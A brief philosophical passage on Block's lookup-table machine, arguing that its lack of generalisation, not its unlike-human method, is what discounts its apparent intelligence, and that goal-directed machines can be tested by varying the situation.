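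A difference in method can still matter. Block's machine looks up every reply in a table, so it fails as soon as the conversation goes beyond the table. We would also discount the success of a person who had memorised the answers to an exam, so our objection is not that the machine works differently from people. Researchers who find an unfamiliar process behind a machine's pursuit of a goal can test it in the same way, by changing the situation and seeing whether the machine still finds a way to the goal.
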